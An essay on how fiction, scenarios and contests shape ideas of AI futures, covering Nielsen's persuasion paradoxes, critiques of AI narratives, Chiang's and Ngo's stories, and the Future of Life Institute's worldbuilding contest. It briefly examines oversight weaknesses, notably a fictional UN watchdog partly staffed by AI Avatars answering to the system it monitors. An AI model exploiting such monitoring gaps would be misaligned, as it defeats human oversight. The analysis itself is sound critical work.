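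They also worry that attention to a bad future can help to cause it. In their older example, Oedipus's father heard a prophecy that his son would kill him and ordered the child's death. The boy survived, grew up elsewhere and killed his father without recognising him. Their modern example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that Yudkowsky got him interested in AI. This is one of the clearer cases of writing about AI changing what somebody built, though Yudkowsky presumably wanted the opposite result.

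In Laine and Hinder's own imagined future, AI does the chores, tutors everyone and negotiates cheaply on people's behalf, which leaves humans free to pursue art, friendship and difficult hobbies. To show that people can live well without having to work, they point to groups who already had plenty, including the Victorian upper class, successful San Francisco founders and visitors to the Burning Man festival. The Victorian example is a poor one because servants did the work, which a story told from a servant's point of view would have made clear.

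Some readers wanted something stranger. One commenter hoped to visit ancient Greece in a perfect simulation and expected a friendly superintelligence to solve ageing within days. Laine and Hinder's side replied that the steps in between deserve discussion because the world will probably pass through many of them, even if quickly.

Two years later, *Mapping Positive Visions* found that specialists had plenty of good endings to choose from. It sorts most of them into five groups, which people could combine:

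| Vision | How it would work | A gap the survey identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | AI makes resources so plentiful and bargaining so cheap that cooperation pays better than conflict | What prevents a last scramble for power before the abundance arrives |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and anyone can leave | Who could protect the right to leave against a far more capable AI system |
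| Waypoint | Humanity puts off permanent choices until it understands more | How to become safe enough to wait without making permanent choices first |
| Cosmic bargain | AI successors leave humans a limited share of the universe | Why the AI systems would agree |
| Preference extrapolation | AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly | How anyone could check the answer |

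Most of these visions describe a stable world and say little about how to reach it, a fault that Sanchez and colleagues also found in academic work on the far future. The survey treats this as the most serious gap because the transition is the dangerous period, when AI is advancing, nobody has built the institutions to manage it, and it is still undecided who will hold power. It is also the period that people alive now could influence. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy proposal told year by year, is one attempt to fill the gap.

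The survey is more critical of the heads of AI companies, who usually describe success as curing cancer and producing cheap energy. Nearly everyone wants these things, so mentioning them settles little. People would still have to decide who governs and would still compete for status, which stays scarce however much is produced.

The survey draws almost entirely on AI safety researchers, effective altruists, rationalists and analytic philosophers, and it acknowledges having little from religious or non-Western thought. We can't infer what a voter or a minister can picture from five visions that circulate among these groups. The students in Budapest, who mostly imagined good futures as the present with less housework, are probably closer to the general public. So the third premise is half right. Specialists have many visions of a good future but few accounts of how to reach one, and most other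 people seem to lack both.

Imagining mostly bad futures is less clearly a problem. Nielsen observes that people respond better to a threat the worse they expect it to be, citing the treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. He also writes that people who imagine only bad futures will probably get one. The two claims are compatible if people respond best to fear when they can also see what to do. By the time governments acted on the ozone layer, Du Pont had been working on substitutes for years. A frightening story about AI may likewise be useful if it includes a decision that would have prevented the disaster and explains what people would have had to give up.

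### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

*Mapping Positive Visions* says that fiction makes a future feel real in a way that analysis seldom does. Its main example is Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live comfortably alongside vastly more intelligent machines. The heads of AI companies often cite the novels as a model, and the survey suggests that they have influenced ideas of a good future as much as any piece of analysis. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the novels' influence.

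Nielsen thinks science fiction is better at developing ideas than at inventing them. Arthur C. Clarke, often credited with the communications satellite, was popularising an earlier proposal by Herman Potočnik. Writers also have little incentive to invent technology that would work, since a faster-than-light engine is easy to write about and useful to a plot whether or not physics allows one. Few novelists know enough science to come up with something like the quantum computer. Fiction may do better with rules, jobs and habits. Nielsen regrets that his own sketch of a wonderful future is full of new materials and new kinds of mind but includes little about how people would live together.

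New options help people steer only if they can tell which ones to speed up. Nielsen's main objection to differential technological development is that they often can't. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked purely defensive, but many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that can block retaliation has less to fear from striking first. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, might help humans keep up with superintelligent AI, but they might also let a company or government influence what people think. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call them "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. Even vaccines can help an attacker who gives them only to his own side.

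A story can show both uses if its author knows about them. A novel about the missile shield might open with a mother who moves her children back to the capital because she no longer fears an attack. The next chapter could follow a general in the rival country who realises that if the other side strikes first, its shield will have to stop only the few missiles he has left. He asks for permission to launch at the first warning instead of waiting for confirmation. Neither character has made a mistake, and a reader who has met them will find it hard to keep thinking of the shield as only a defence.

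But the novel can't show which effect is larger. Nielsen believes vaccines are clearly protective on balance. A vaccine that saves ten million people makes a weaker plot than a government that withholds it from a rebel province, so a novelist would give the withholding most of the pages. Readers could then conclude that the two uses were about equally important.

It is hard to say whether alignment is a protective technology. A system that does exactly what its user wants is safer than one that pursues its own goals, but if it is powerful enough, it is also more useful to a terrorist. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen claims that much alignment research, though well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Researchers who see alignment as the protective technology would dispute that, and a story about one laboratory couldn't settle it. For such questions, Nielsen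 recommends repeated assessments by independent people with different backgrounds, and historical studies of technologies whose effects surprised everyone. He wants this done soon because funders already award money on the assumption that they can tell which technologies are protective.

Comparing several futures may avoid part of the difficulty. *Mapping Positive Visions* finds that tools for reasoning, forecasting and negotiating would help in nearly all of its five groups, so people who want different futures could still agree to fund them. Although software that helps countries reach a treaty could also help companies fix prices, the finding is useful, and it could not have come from a single vision.

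### Describing a catastrophe in detail

People who doubt that AI could destroy humanity often ask for a detailed account of how it would happen. Nielsen thinks that this is a reasonable request and almost impossible to meet. He has written since *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) about three "persuasion paradoxes" that stand in the way:

- If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding that route didn't take superhuman intelligence.
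- If an argument that disaster is coming is strong enough, people will probably act on it and prevent the disaster.
- The most direct way to convince people is to describe a concrete route to extinction, but most people who could do so are wisely reluctant to work one out or publish it.

A superintelligence in a novel can only be as clever as its author can make it, so a sceptical reader can always object that people would have seen its plan coming. If the author hides the plan, the same reader can call the book vague. Nielsen's example is William Leahy, the American admiral who called the atomic bomb "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and was sure it would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives. Without nuclear physics, the idea that pushing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city would have sounded like bad science fiction.

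A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If officials read a novel about an AI system that shuts down hospitals and then disconnect their hospital networks from the internet, no shutdown occurs, and critics can call the author hysterical. This makes warnings hard to judge afterwards, because the hospitals stay open whether the warning was wrong or effective.

Fiction can partly avoid the third problem. A writer can describe an epidemic in detail, from the first odd case in a village clinic to the empty supermarkets, without explaining how anyone made the virus. Readers may learn what living through the disaster would be like and which institutions would fail first, but not whether anyone could start it, which is what the sceptic wanted to know.

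The three paradoxes explain why good evidence about extinction is scarce, but they aren't evidence themselves. Someone who believed in an imaginary danger could use all three to excuse the lack of proof. Nielsen points out that when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they gave him specific claims about which materials would split and why that would cause an explosion. Physicists could check those claims. The paradoxes matter less for the smaller dangers that most stories about AI could usefully cover, such as a bank that can no longer explain its decisions, because imagining these dangers doesn't take superhuman intelligence and describing them doesn't help terrorists.

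### Who gains from a story about the future

Some critics think that stories about AI already have too much influence on policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from three sources that agree on very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence will probably wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen promises nearly unlimited abundance if governments stay out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute argues that AI will deepen existing injustice unless the communities it affects gain power over it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each text presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy, which leaves little room for any other policy.

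They see the same habit in government. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold for regulation of 10²⁶ computing operations going into a system. In their view, this assumes that danger grows steadily with size and neglects harms that appear only when people use a system. They also cite research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that official AI policies in China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments that say so tend to invest heavily, and then need the prediction to come true to justify the expense.

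The evidence for the main claim is thin. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one text from each group, and they acknowledge that they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. "Fixed" is also too strong for the texts they chose. A warning that disaster will follow unless governments stop a technology presents two futures, one of which the reader is meant to prefer. The Distributed AI Research Institute even includes refusing to build a system as an option. A better criticism is that each text offers few choices, since a reader of any one of them would hardly guess that the other two remedies exist.

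In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) examines who profits from imagined futures. Ordinary hype about a product ends in success or disappointment within a few years. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some distant, uncertain date, so the people who make it can keep raising money without being proved wrong. It relies on what he calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that investors, officials and journalists don't recognise as imagined because scientists and engineers describe them. He argues that the vagueness of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is useful to companies, and cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define it by profits of at least $100 billion.

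He offers this as theory and doesn't test it. The fact that somebody gains from a prediction isn't evidence that it's false, and some of the predictions he cites give dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. A single 50% estimate can't be proved wrong, but anyone can compare it with the state of AI in 2028.

Belsunces Gonçalves exempts novels and films from the charge because their audiences know that they are fiction. Knowing this gives some protection, though the fiction label made little difference to Green and Brock's readers. The charge applies more strongly to forms between the novel and the forecast. A dated scenario by well-informed people, with charts and footnotes, draws authority from research in much the way he describes. Publishing a second scenario with a different outcome and telling readers who paid for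 the work can reduce the danger. Neither step would help much if a rich sponsor could promote one future widely while everyone else had to write in their spare time.

### What one story might be worth

The fifth premise is partly a matter of arithmetic, which an invented example can show. Suppose that in year 5 a new AI tool makes it possible for a small group to design a deadly virus. In year 8 a country finishes a network of sensors that can detect any new virus early enough to contain it. During the three years between, the risk of a disastrous epidemic is 2% a year, and afterwards it is zero. The chance of at least one disaster is:

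1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059, or about 5.9%.

If the government pays to finish the sensors two years sooner, in year 6, the country is exposed for only one year and the risk falls to 2%. The decision therefore removes about 3.9 percentage points of risk. Now suppose that a novel about the epidemic raises the chance of that decision by one percentage point. The novel's contribution is:

0.01 × 0.039 ≈ 0.0004, or about 4 in 10,000.

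If the epidemic would kill a million people, this is equivalent to saving about 390 lives on average, which makes a year of a novelist's time look like a bargain. But the result depends on numbers that are not equally well known:

| Change to the example | Risk the novel removes, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 388 |
| Yearly risk is 1% | 197 |
| Yearly risk is 4% | 753 |
| Sensors arrive only one year sooner | 192 |
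| Novel raises the chance of the decision by 0.01 points | 4 |

Experts could easily be wrong about the yearly risk by a factor of two, which would roughly halve or double the answer. The estimate of the novel's effect on the decision could be off by a factor of a hundred or more. The experiments on persuasion measured small changes in the attitudes of thousands of people. Here a dozen officials make one decision, under pressure from budgets, lobbyists and the news, and nobody can observe what they would have decided without the novel.

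The novel could also do harm. If its hero prepared for epidemics by collecting dangerous viruses, officials might copy him. If their research brought the weapon forward to year 4, the country would be exposed for four years and the risk would rise by 1.9 points, to about 7.8%. That increase is about half the size of the reduction the right decision would have achieved, so the novel would do more harm than good if it were more than about twice as likely to lead to this mistake as to the earlier sensors. Nielsen's examples suggest that such mistakes are easy to make, but nobody knows how often stories cause them.

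When the stakes are this high, the calculation makes nearly any story with a positive effect look worth writing, so it is a poor way to choose between stories, or between a novel and a ten-page briefing. The briefing costs less and, judging by research on persuasion, might influence the officials almost as much. A sponsor could at least narrow the uncertainty by asking officials, before they read the novel, which options they were considering, and checking a year later which ones they had pursued. This would show whether anything had changed, but not whether the novel caused it.

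## Two stories about living with AI: Ted Chiang and Richard Ngo

Ted Chiang, an American science fiction writer, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also writes fiction, have each written a story about people who live with AI for many years. The characters face decisions such as whether to keep a digital pet after its maker goes out of business, or whether to switch on the assistant in a pair of glasses. The stories, which are not predictions, show how a writer can use one or two lives to portray a change so gradual that the people living through it might hardly notice.

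### A pet that takes twenty years to raise

In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010), a company called Blue Gamma breeds "digients", software creatures that live in a virtual world called Data Earth. They start out knowing practically nothing. A digient run at high speed learns to see and move in about a week, but it has to run in real time while people teach it to talk. Blue Gamma hires Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, to train its mascots. Most customers buy younger digients as pets and do the teaching themselves, and the company makes its money by selling virtual food.

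A hundred thousand people buy a digient in the first year. But the digients become more demanding as they grow up, and owners begin to suspend them, saving the program's state and stopping it. Jax, one of the mascots, learns that Ana gets paid to play with other digients and asks for a job, so that he can pay her to play with him. Blue Gamma breeds a new line meant to stay docile forever, but too few people buy it, and the company closes. Ana takes Jax home. Derek Brooks, who designed the digients' faces, takes two called Marco and Polo.

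A few years later, the company that runs Data Earth merges it into a newer virtual world, Real Space. Digients from other companies can move there, but Jax can't, because his software has no version for Real Space and Blue Gamma no longer exists to write one. The remaining owners run a private copy of Data Earth, where Jax can explore whole continents but has almost nobody to talk to. Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, suggests that "The Lifecycle of Software Products" would have been as good a title, because so much of the plot depends on commerce. Yaziji (2024), in *The Moth and the Bat*, likewise blames the logic of digital capitalism for making the digients obsolete.

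Rewriting the software would make sense for a company with several hundred thousand customers, but only about twenty owners are left. Chiang gives no price, but if the work cost $2 million, 400,000 customers could cover it for $5 each, while twenty owners would have to pay $100,000 each. The rewrite can go unfunded even if nobody wishes Jax harm. The owners look for volunteers, but programmers prefer newer projects. They ask for donations, but donors are already tired of hearing about real endangered species.

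### Who can agree to what

The owners also approach companies. Exponential Appliances, which makes household robots and hopes to build superhuman AI, sends two researchers to meet the digients. The deal falls through when Ana admits she would like Jax to become a legal person, because Exponential wants a superintelligent product rather than the employee she is offering. Polytope isn't interested in Jax, but it would pay Ana very well to train another breed of digient if she wore a drug patch that made her feel affection for the digients she trained.

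Binary Desire, which makes sex dolls, would pay for all the rewriting in return for the right to sell copies of the digients as sexual partners. It would first edit each copy's "reward map", the part of its software that determines what it enjoys, so that the copy fell in love with its buyer.

Ana objects that this is coercion even if the copies enjoy it. The company's representative replies that children don't choose to become sexual either. Marco makes a better argument when he tells Derek that Blue Gamma already made him like everything he likes now. He thinks it would be wrong to edit a digient who didn't want it, but not one who had agreed beforehand. Ana answers that Jax and Marco have never had a job or a romance, so they can't know what they would be agreeing to. Derek eventually sees that this is a trap, because the digients will never get the experience they need to decide how to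 leave their empty world as long as they live in it.

Ana also dislikes what the customers would get, which she doesn't consider a relationship. A customer could keep restoring a digient from a saved copy until he had a version that suited him, so he would never have to accommodate its wishes.

Digients in the story can get legal rights only through a workaround. Courts haven't stopped animal shelters from killing unwanted dogs, so the owners don't expect courts to protect software. A lawyer, Gerald Hecht, therefore registers a corporation for his digient, Voyl, who can then own property, sign contracts and sue. Hecht still makes most of the decisions as director. Marco and Polo want the same arrangement. Derek says they aren't ready, and Marco asks whether being ready means always agreeing with him. Derek has to admit that it doesn't, because legal personhood would be wordplay if a digient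 could never make what his owner considers a mistake. Derek also worries about what would happen after his own death, because no organisation supports incorporated digients the way some support people with Down's syndrome who live on their own.

In the end, Derek signs, so a copy of Marco will go to Binary Desire, Jax will get into Real Space, and Ana no longer needs the job with the drug patch. Derek signs partly to spare her that job, but he doesn't tell her this, and she is appalled by his decision. Chiang never says which of them is right, and the novella ends with Ana telling Jax to do his homework. *The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that technology and markets dictate much of what happens to Chiang's characters, but that they can still make choices that ignore utility and economy. That is a good description of Ana's years with Jax, but it fits Derek's decision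 less well. He gives a company what it wants because he has run out of other ways to pay.

### How Chiang thinks minds develop

The plot depends on the assumption that experience is, in Chiang's phrase, "algorithmically incompressible". By the time she meets the researchers from Exponential, Ana believes that the common sense a person gains from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create. Elsewhere in the novella, researchers try to save time by leaving copies of literate digients on fast-running islands stocked with books. The first groups all run wild, and none of the later ones comes close to building a civilisation. A rival breed will study alone, but its members are obsessive. One talks about nothing but puzzles. Another, a personal assistant, pines for the man who trained him, and it takes several years to raise a version that will work for anybody else.

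Chiang chose these failures, so they aren't evidence, but they are consistent with what he has said outside fiction. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang has argued against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI programs endlessly design better versions of themselves. Yeh, who interviewed him for The Believer, quotes his idea that it takes at least twenty years of steady effort to "make a useful person".

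Companies make large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, in almost the opposite way. In the first stage, which takes months at most, a company trains a model to predict what comes next in far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The company then trains it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers and partly on problems whose solutions a computer can check. A language model writes fluent sentences on the day of its release, while Jax still drops his articles and many of his verbs after more than a decade of lessons.

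Language models are strong evidence against Ana's belief that experience is the only teacher, at least for language and programming. A weaker version of her belief might still hold, because the people who wrote the models' training text had already spent their twenty years in the world, and the models may be learning from their experience second-hand. Ana also expects upbringing to produce judgement that people could trust with an important decision, and researchers still disagree about how far language models have such judgement.

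Another difference is that Ana shaped Jax by raising him, whereas millions of people can use the same language model without changing it. Products that remember a user generally save notes about past conversations and give them back to the model. The novella's account of dependence, which doesn't rely on any theory of how minds develop, has aged much better. Anyone who relies on a system that runs on a company's computers can lose it when the company changes its plans.

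### Nine steps from a pair of glasses

Ngo begins with a more familiar product. The unnamed programmer in Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* (2025) has worn augmented reality glasses, which lay images over what he sees, for several months without switching on their AI assistant. He dislikes the idea of something watching and judging him. He is also lonely and sees little point in the future. By the end of the story, he belongs to a group mind and is ready to leave for another star. He gets there in roughly nine steps:

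| What he accepts | Why he accepts it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant in his glasses | Every app has its own AI, which is a nuisance | The assistant can use everything the glasses have recorded |
| 2. Messages in images | A friend who uses them is much quicker and wittier than he is | After a month he rarely reads text |
| 3. A simulation of his own reasoning | He has no time to think about all the information he now takes in | It advises him in his own voice and attends meetings for him |
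| 4. A brain scanner at his desk | The simulation still sounds slightly alien | The AI works directly from his brain activity |
| 5. A portable headset | Scanners have improved | He runs copies of parts of his mind on distant computers |
| 6. A surgical implant | He feels uneasy about shutting the copies down | The implant can write their memories into his brain |
| 7. Life without a body | His brain has become the slowest part of him | He and his wife, Elena, let their bodies die |
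| 8. A merger with Elena | They no longer want to be separate | They become one person, whom Ngo calls "ze" |
| 9. A group mind | Ze has always wanted to belong | Ze thinks together with friends, though each keeps an identity |

Most of the steps in Ngo's story solve a problem that an earlier step created. The main character has brain surgery because he feels bad about switching off copies of parts of his mind, and he only has the copies because he bought the headset. On a list of future technologies, a brain implant would look very different from an assistant that saves people from juggling apps. Because Ngo follows one man from the assistant to the implant, the surgery comes across as considerate.

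There is a good case for stopping at the third step, when the man begins taking advice from a machine that sounds like him and knows his weaknesses. It prompts him to ask Elena on a date. Many readers would probably stop later, at the surgery, which he spends weeks thinking about because it is the first step that lets a machine change his brain as well as read it. Others might go on until the seventh step, when he and Elena hold hands in a hospital while their bodies die. Ngo covers this in a few sentences, and the man hardly notices the moment when it happens. A reader who intends to refuse the surgery might already be relying on a machine's advice by the time she has to decide.

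The story follows someone who accepts at each of the nine steps. If one person in ten refused at each step, only about 39% would accept all nine. Ngo mentions that billions of people keep their bodies, or move their minds to computers but remain individuals. He doesn't say what their lives are like, or whether a programmer who never switched on the assistant could still find work.

Near the beginning, the assistant predicts that the man will one day look back and love the person he is now. He laughs and accuses it of making things up, but in the last lines he does look back on his younger self with love. A trusting reader will conclude that the assistant understood him, while a more suspicious one may remember Marco's point that a company can make someone like whatever it wants him to. By the end, the man has spent decades under the influence of machines, so his contentment isn't independent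 evidence that they were good for him.

The same difficulty affects his final decision. The group mind can't agree on whether to join the colonisation of other stars, so it splits up to let each member choose. He can now consent as an individual, but he has almost forgotten how to be one. Alone in his head for the first time in decades, he is so lonely that he decides at once to go. The new colony will be close to a single organism made of a billion minds.

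### The collection and two of its readers

Ngo used the story's title for a collection of 22 stories, which he announced for December 2025. In his *Book Announcement*, he says the stories share the theme of people struggling to hold on to their identities while technology changes radically. In "The Biggest Short", for example, two traders who make a fortune from other people's reputations have trouble keeping their own. The title story is an odd fit for this theme because its main character is happiest when he stops struggling.

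*The Gentle Romance Book Review*, whose author received a free copy, gives the collection four out of five. It describes the stories as a range of mostly realistic possibilities and recommends them to outsiders who want to know what people in AI think is coming. It says the book doesn't make literal predictions but does shape readers' expectations in a way that helps them prepare for the next few decades. The stories probably couldn't do that unless readers treated them, at least partly, as predictions.

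In his review of *The Gentle Romance*, Deane Barker reports that he gave up about three quarters of the way through. He thinks he may have understood one story, about a worker who abuses his AI agents. The others seemed to him to reveal as little as possible and then end vaguely. He had learned of the book from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who found more insights per page in it than in anything else he had read for a long time.

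The favourable reviewer already assumed that minds would copy and merge themselves, and was pleased to find stories that matched those expectations. Two reviews are too few to show how most people respond, but if this reaction is typical, fiction like Ngo's may do more to make a future vivid for people who already believe in it than to explain it to anyone else. The title story is a partial exception, because it starts with a lonely man on his way to work and adds one new thing at a time.

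### What one or two lives can't show

Chiang's novella won the Hugo and Locus awards for best novella. Tangent Online's review, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, called it seminal, while Fantasy Literature's review, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects by Ted Chiang*, said its ideas needed a full novel and criticized clumsy transitions such as "Another year passes". The transitions are abrupt, but they put readers in the position of a relative who visits once a year and sees at a glance how much a child has grown.

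Each story leaves out problems that are central to the other. If the firm that runs the copies of the man's mind in *The Gentle Romance* failed after the fifth step, much as Blue Gamma fails in Chiang's story, parts of his mind would be on computers that a liquidator wanted to sell. He would have to find out what the buyer intended to do with them. Ngo never mentions a failed company or a monthly bill, even when the man's mind takes up hundreds of AI chips. Attachments create problems for Chiang's characters. Ana has to replace a robot wrist that Jax breaks while doing a cartwheel, and Derek's attachment to Marco and Polo helps to end his marriage.

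Ngo shows how AI might change the person who uses it, which Chiang mostly doesn't explore. Chiang's Ana is the same sort of person at the end as at the beginning. The one product that would alter her feelings, the drug patch, is offered separately, so she can recognise and refuse it, whereas Ngo's man in the glasses never gets such a clear choice.

Chiang and Ngo both write very little about governments. In Chiang's world, a company can sell a torture chamber stocked with unowned digients, and no regulator appears. In Ngo's, humanity decides to colonise the stars, and Ngo doesn't say which countries take part. Chiang's companies compete with one another, but neither author includes an arms race or a treaty.

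Chiang and Ngo also assume that the AI in their stories is safe. Blue Gamma breeds its digients to be good company, and nobody in the novella has any reason to fear them. The assistant in the glasses calls its mind alien, yet it gives the man excellent advice, and Ngo doesn't explain how its makers achieved that. Of the six uncertainties in the Government Office for Science's scenarios, Chiang and Ngo focus mainly on adoption and treat security as solved.

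This is partly because the stories follow a few private lives. A man on his commute doesn't attend negotiations about AI safety, though he might read about them. But the limitation affects how far readers should trust either path. The assistant also tells the man that extreme poverty, one of his worries, will disappear within a few decades. The story never returns to the subject, so readers learn that he is happy but not what happens to the hundreds of millions of people he was worried about.

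### What the authors want from fiction

Time asked Chiang in an interview whether science fiction could help popularise the idea that machines can bewitch people with language while having no executive function. He was sceptical. He said that all art is political and can promote good ideas, but he didn't want science fiction to put anything above being good art. In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he said that when an idea keeps coming back to him for months or years, he asks whether it might illuminate an interesting philosophical question. *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* works this way. It gives readers a much clearer view of what is right and wrong with Binary Desire's offer, but it doesn't recommend a policy.

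Ngo's *Book Announcement* states no goal for the stories beyond his hope that people will enjoy them. He suspects that static text will soon stop being the best way to tell stories and wants to work out what will replace the short story.

Max Harms, who works on alignment, wrote *Red Heart*, a thriller about a national AI project. Its characters include several kinds of Chinese communist, so it covers some of the politics that Chiang and Ngo leave out. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, Harms says he hopes the novel will help people think carefully about AI and connect with people in other countries instead of racing them. He also wants other scientists to write fiction, because he thinks almost none of it is based on today's AI.

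Harms's best example of a story with political influence is *WarGames*, a film in which a teenage hacker nearly starts a world war. Ronald Reagan watched it in 1983 and ordered a security review, which found that the real problem was much worse than he had thought. The first federal directives and laws against malicious hacking followed. The film only led Reagan to ask a question, and his officials had to find the answer. Harms admits that other examples may be coincidences. Reagan had once starred in a film about a weapon similar to his proposed missile shield, but he may simply have thought the shield was a good idea.

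Harms also accepts that most of what makes fiction persuasive works equally well for falsehoods. He once told someone important at a party that Disney didn't own Disney World, which he had read in a science fiction novel and remembered as a surprising fact. He thinks the risk is greatest on subjects that readers know too little about to notice a mistake, such as AI.

He advises writers to draw attention to whatever they are unsure of, and to let readers think about it before revealing how the story handles it. Chiang does this with the question of Marco's consent, which his characters argue about for weeks before Derek signs. Ngo's programmer asks whether the image messages might contain subliminal ones, but he tries them when he gets home and the question never comes up again.

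## Asking others to imagine: the Future of Life Institute's contest and smaller workshops

Chiang, Ngo and Harms chose their own subjects, but an organisation that wants to see many futures can set the subject and ask other people to fill in the details. In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute invited anyone in the world to describe a good future that included artificial general intelligence (AGI), and offered more than $100,000 in prizes. Academics have tried similar exercises with ten people or fewer. The organisers always settle part of the answer in advance by choosing whom to ask and what participants must assume.

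### The rules of the contest

Entrants didn't have to describe a likely future. Their worlds had to be plausible, desirable and consistent with seven ground rules:

- It is 2045.
- AGI has been around for five years or more.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China have kept up a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
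- There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its future looks bright.

Each entry had four parts. The longest was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for every year. The judges marked down incomplete timelines and disqualified any that covered fewer than ten years. Entrants also wrote two short stories, each following someone through a day in 2045, and made an original piece of art, music or film. Finally, they answered 14 questions, mostly in under 250 words each. They had to explain, for example, how people had kept AGI safe, whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest, and how the world had avoided an arms race. They also had to say how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% could expect to live, and which human rights were better or worse protected than in 2022.

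The contest's timeline made entrants explain how the world would get from the present to the future they imagined, which most visions of a good future leave out. The stories made them decide how that future would work in detail. In the Future of Life Institute's 2022 podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest*, Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, gives the example of a character who gets into a self-driving car. The writer then has to decide who owns the car and whether it spies on a passenger who has been drinking.

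The first prize was $20,000. There were also two second prizes of $10,000, five third prizes of $2,000 and ten fourth prizes of $1,000, and the judges could award up to five more prizes of $2,000. If every winner worked alone, the prizes would total at most $70,000, but the institute paid teams more. A team of five got double, so each member received two fifths of a lone winner's prize.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams, with 352 members from 44 countries, entered. The judges had a month to choose 20 finalists. The public then had another month to read and comment on the finalists' worlds, and the judges considered the comments when ranking the winners.

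The institute wanted people to think about the future more positively, and it wanted ideas for its own policy work and grants. It also hoped to meet collaborators from outside its usual circles and to improve its messages to the public. It worried that a vivid picture of disaster can turn people against a technology even if the disaster is improbable. It wanted to offer something hopeful alongside its warnings, but found that it had little to say about what a good future with AGI would contain.

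### A computer under Antarctica

Seven researchers from two Cambridge centres shared second place for a world called Core Central. One of the centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival, summarises the world in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In it, the largest supercomputer ever built lies underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. The supercomputer runs Core Central, which directs continental and regional "Cores" that do administrative work worldwide. The local Cores run largely by themselves because communication and processing have physical limits.

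Most people hardly notice the Cores, whose minds are too alien to talk to. They deal instead with Avatars, jovial AI systems, often with bodies, that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. Many people no longer need to work and spend their time on education or hobbies.

This world avoids disaster in two ways. From the late 2020s, funding for alignment research grows enormously, which lets people build AGI safely. Later, a United Nations agency called the Preservation and Alignment Organisation employs officers to make sure that Core Central considers the values of many cultures when it makes decisions.

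The agency is a weak safeguard because an AI system created it and some of its officers are Avatars, which take instructions from the Cores. A human officer who suspected Core Central of hiding something would have to investigate alongside colleagues in constant contact with it.

In its summary, CSER calls the funding more important than the agency, but doesn't say who paid or why money was enough to solve the problem. It is also unclear how much remains of the balance of power that the rules required. On its podcast, the Future of Life Institute asks whether one AI system for the whole world would take humanity "beyond" nation states, and whether people want that. If the same system administers both China and the United States, the two governments have much less to compete over, unless they compete for control of the system.

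### General AI kept at a distance

Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith won a third prize with Hall of Mirrors. Vassar used to be president of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their world, AGI exists but hardly touches daily life, while narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, changes everything. According to the Future of Life Institute's podcast notes, medicine and therapy are much better than today, but inequality persists and people live in separate media bubbles, which help sustain them but whose views nobody can reconcile. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* quotes a summary saying that most people in this world don't know how to tell whether a stranger online is human.

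In Hall of Mirrors, the world avoids disaster because everyone who has an AGI leaves it unused, or nearly so, for years. A company that used its AGI anyway could presumably make a fortune, and a government might gain a military advantage. Somebody would have to detect and punish cheating in a world whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts. Hall of Mirrors is more believable than most utopias because it portrays human institutions unfavorably, but it is hard to believe that such institutions would maintain this restraint.

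The line between narrow and general AI was easier to draw in early 2022, before ChatGPT. Companies now sell a single model that writes software, summarises contracts and comforts lonely people. A government that wanted to keep general systems away from the public would have to decide whether that model counted as general.

Hall of Mirrors also tests the rule that the future must look bright. The institute asked listeners whether they could get excited about a world with these trade-offs. The judges still gave it a prize, so they evidently didn't require a future without trade-offs.

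*To Light*, by Mako Yass of Auckland, won first prize. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI developers in this world agree on an inspection process that exposes dangers before anyone releases a system. This safeguard comes much earlier than those in the other two, but it works only if the inspectors know what a dangerous system looks like and nobody is building one in secret.

### What a good ending rules out

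The contest's rules drew criticism before the deadline. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users include many people worried about AI, readers of the Future of Life Institute's announcement objected that no plausible story could satisfy the rules. Some expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by changes too fast and strange to describe. They thought five years of AGI with the United States, the EU and China still in balance was nearly contradictory.

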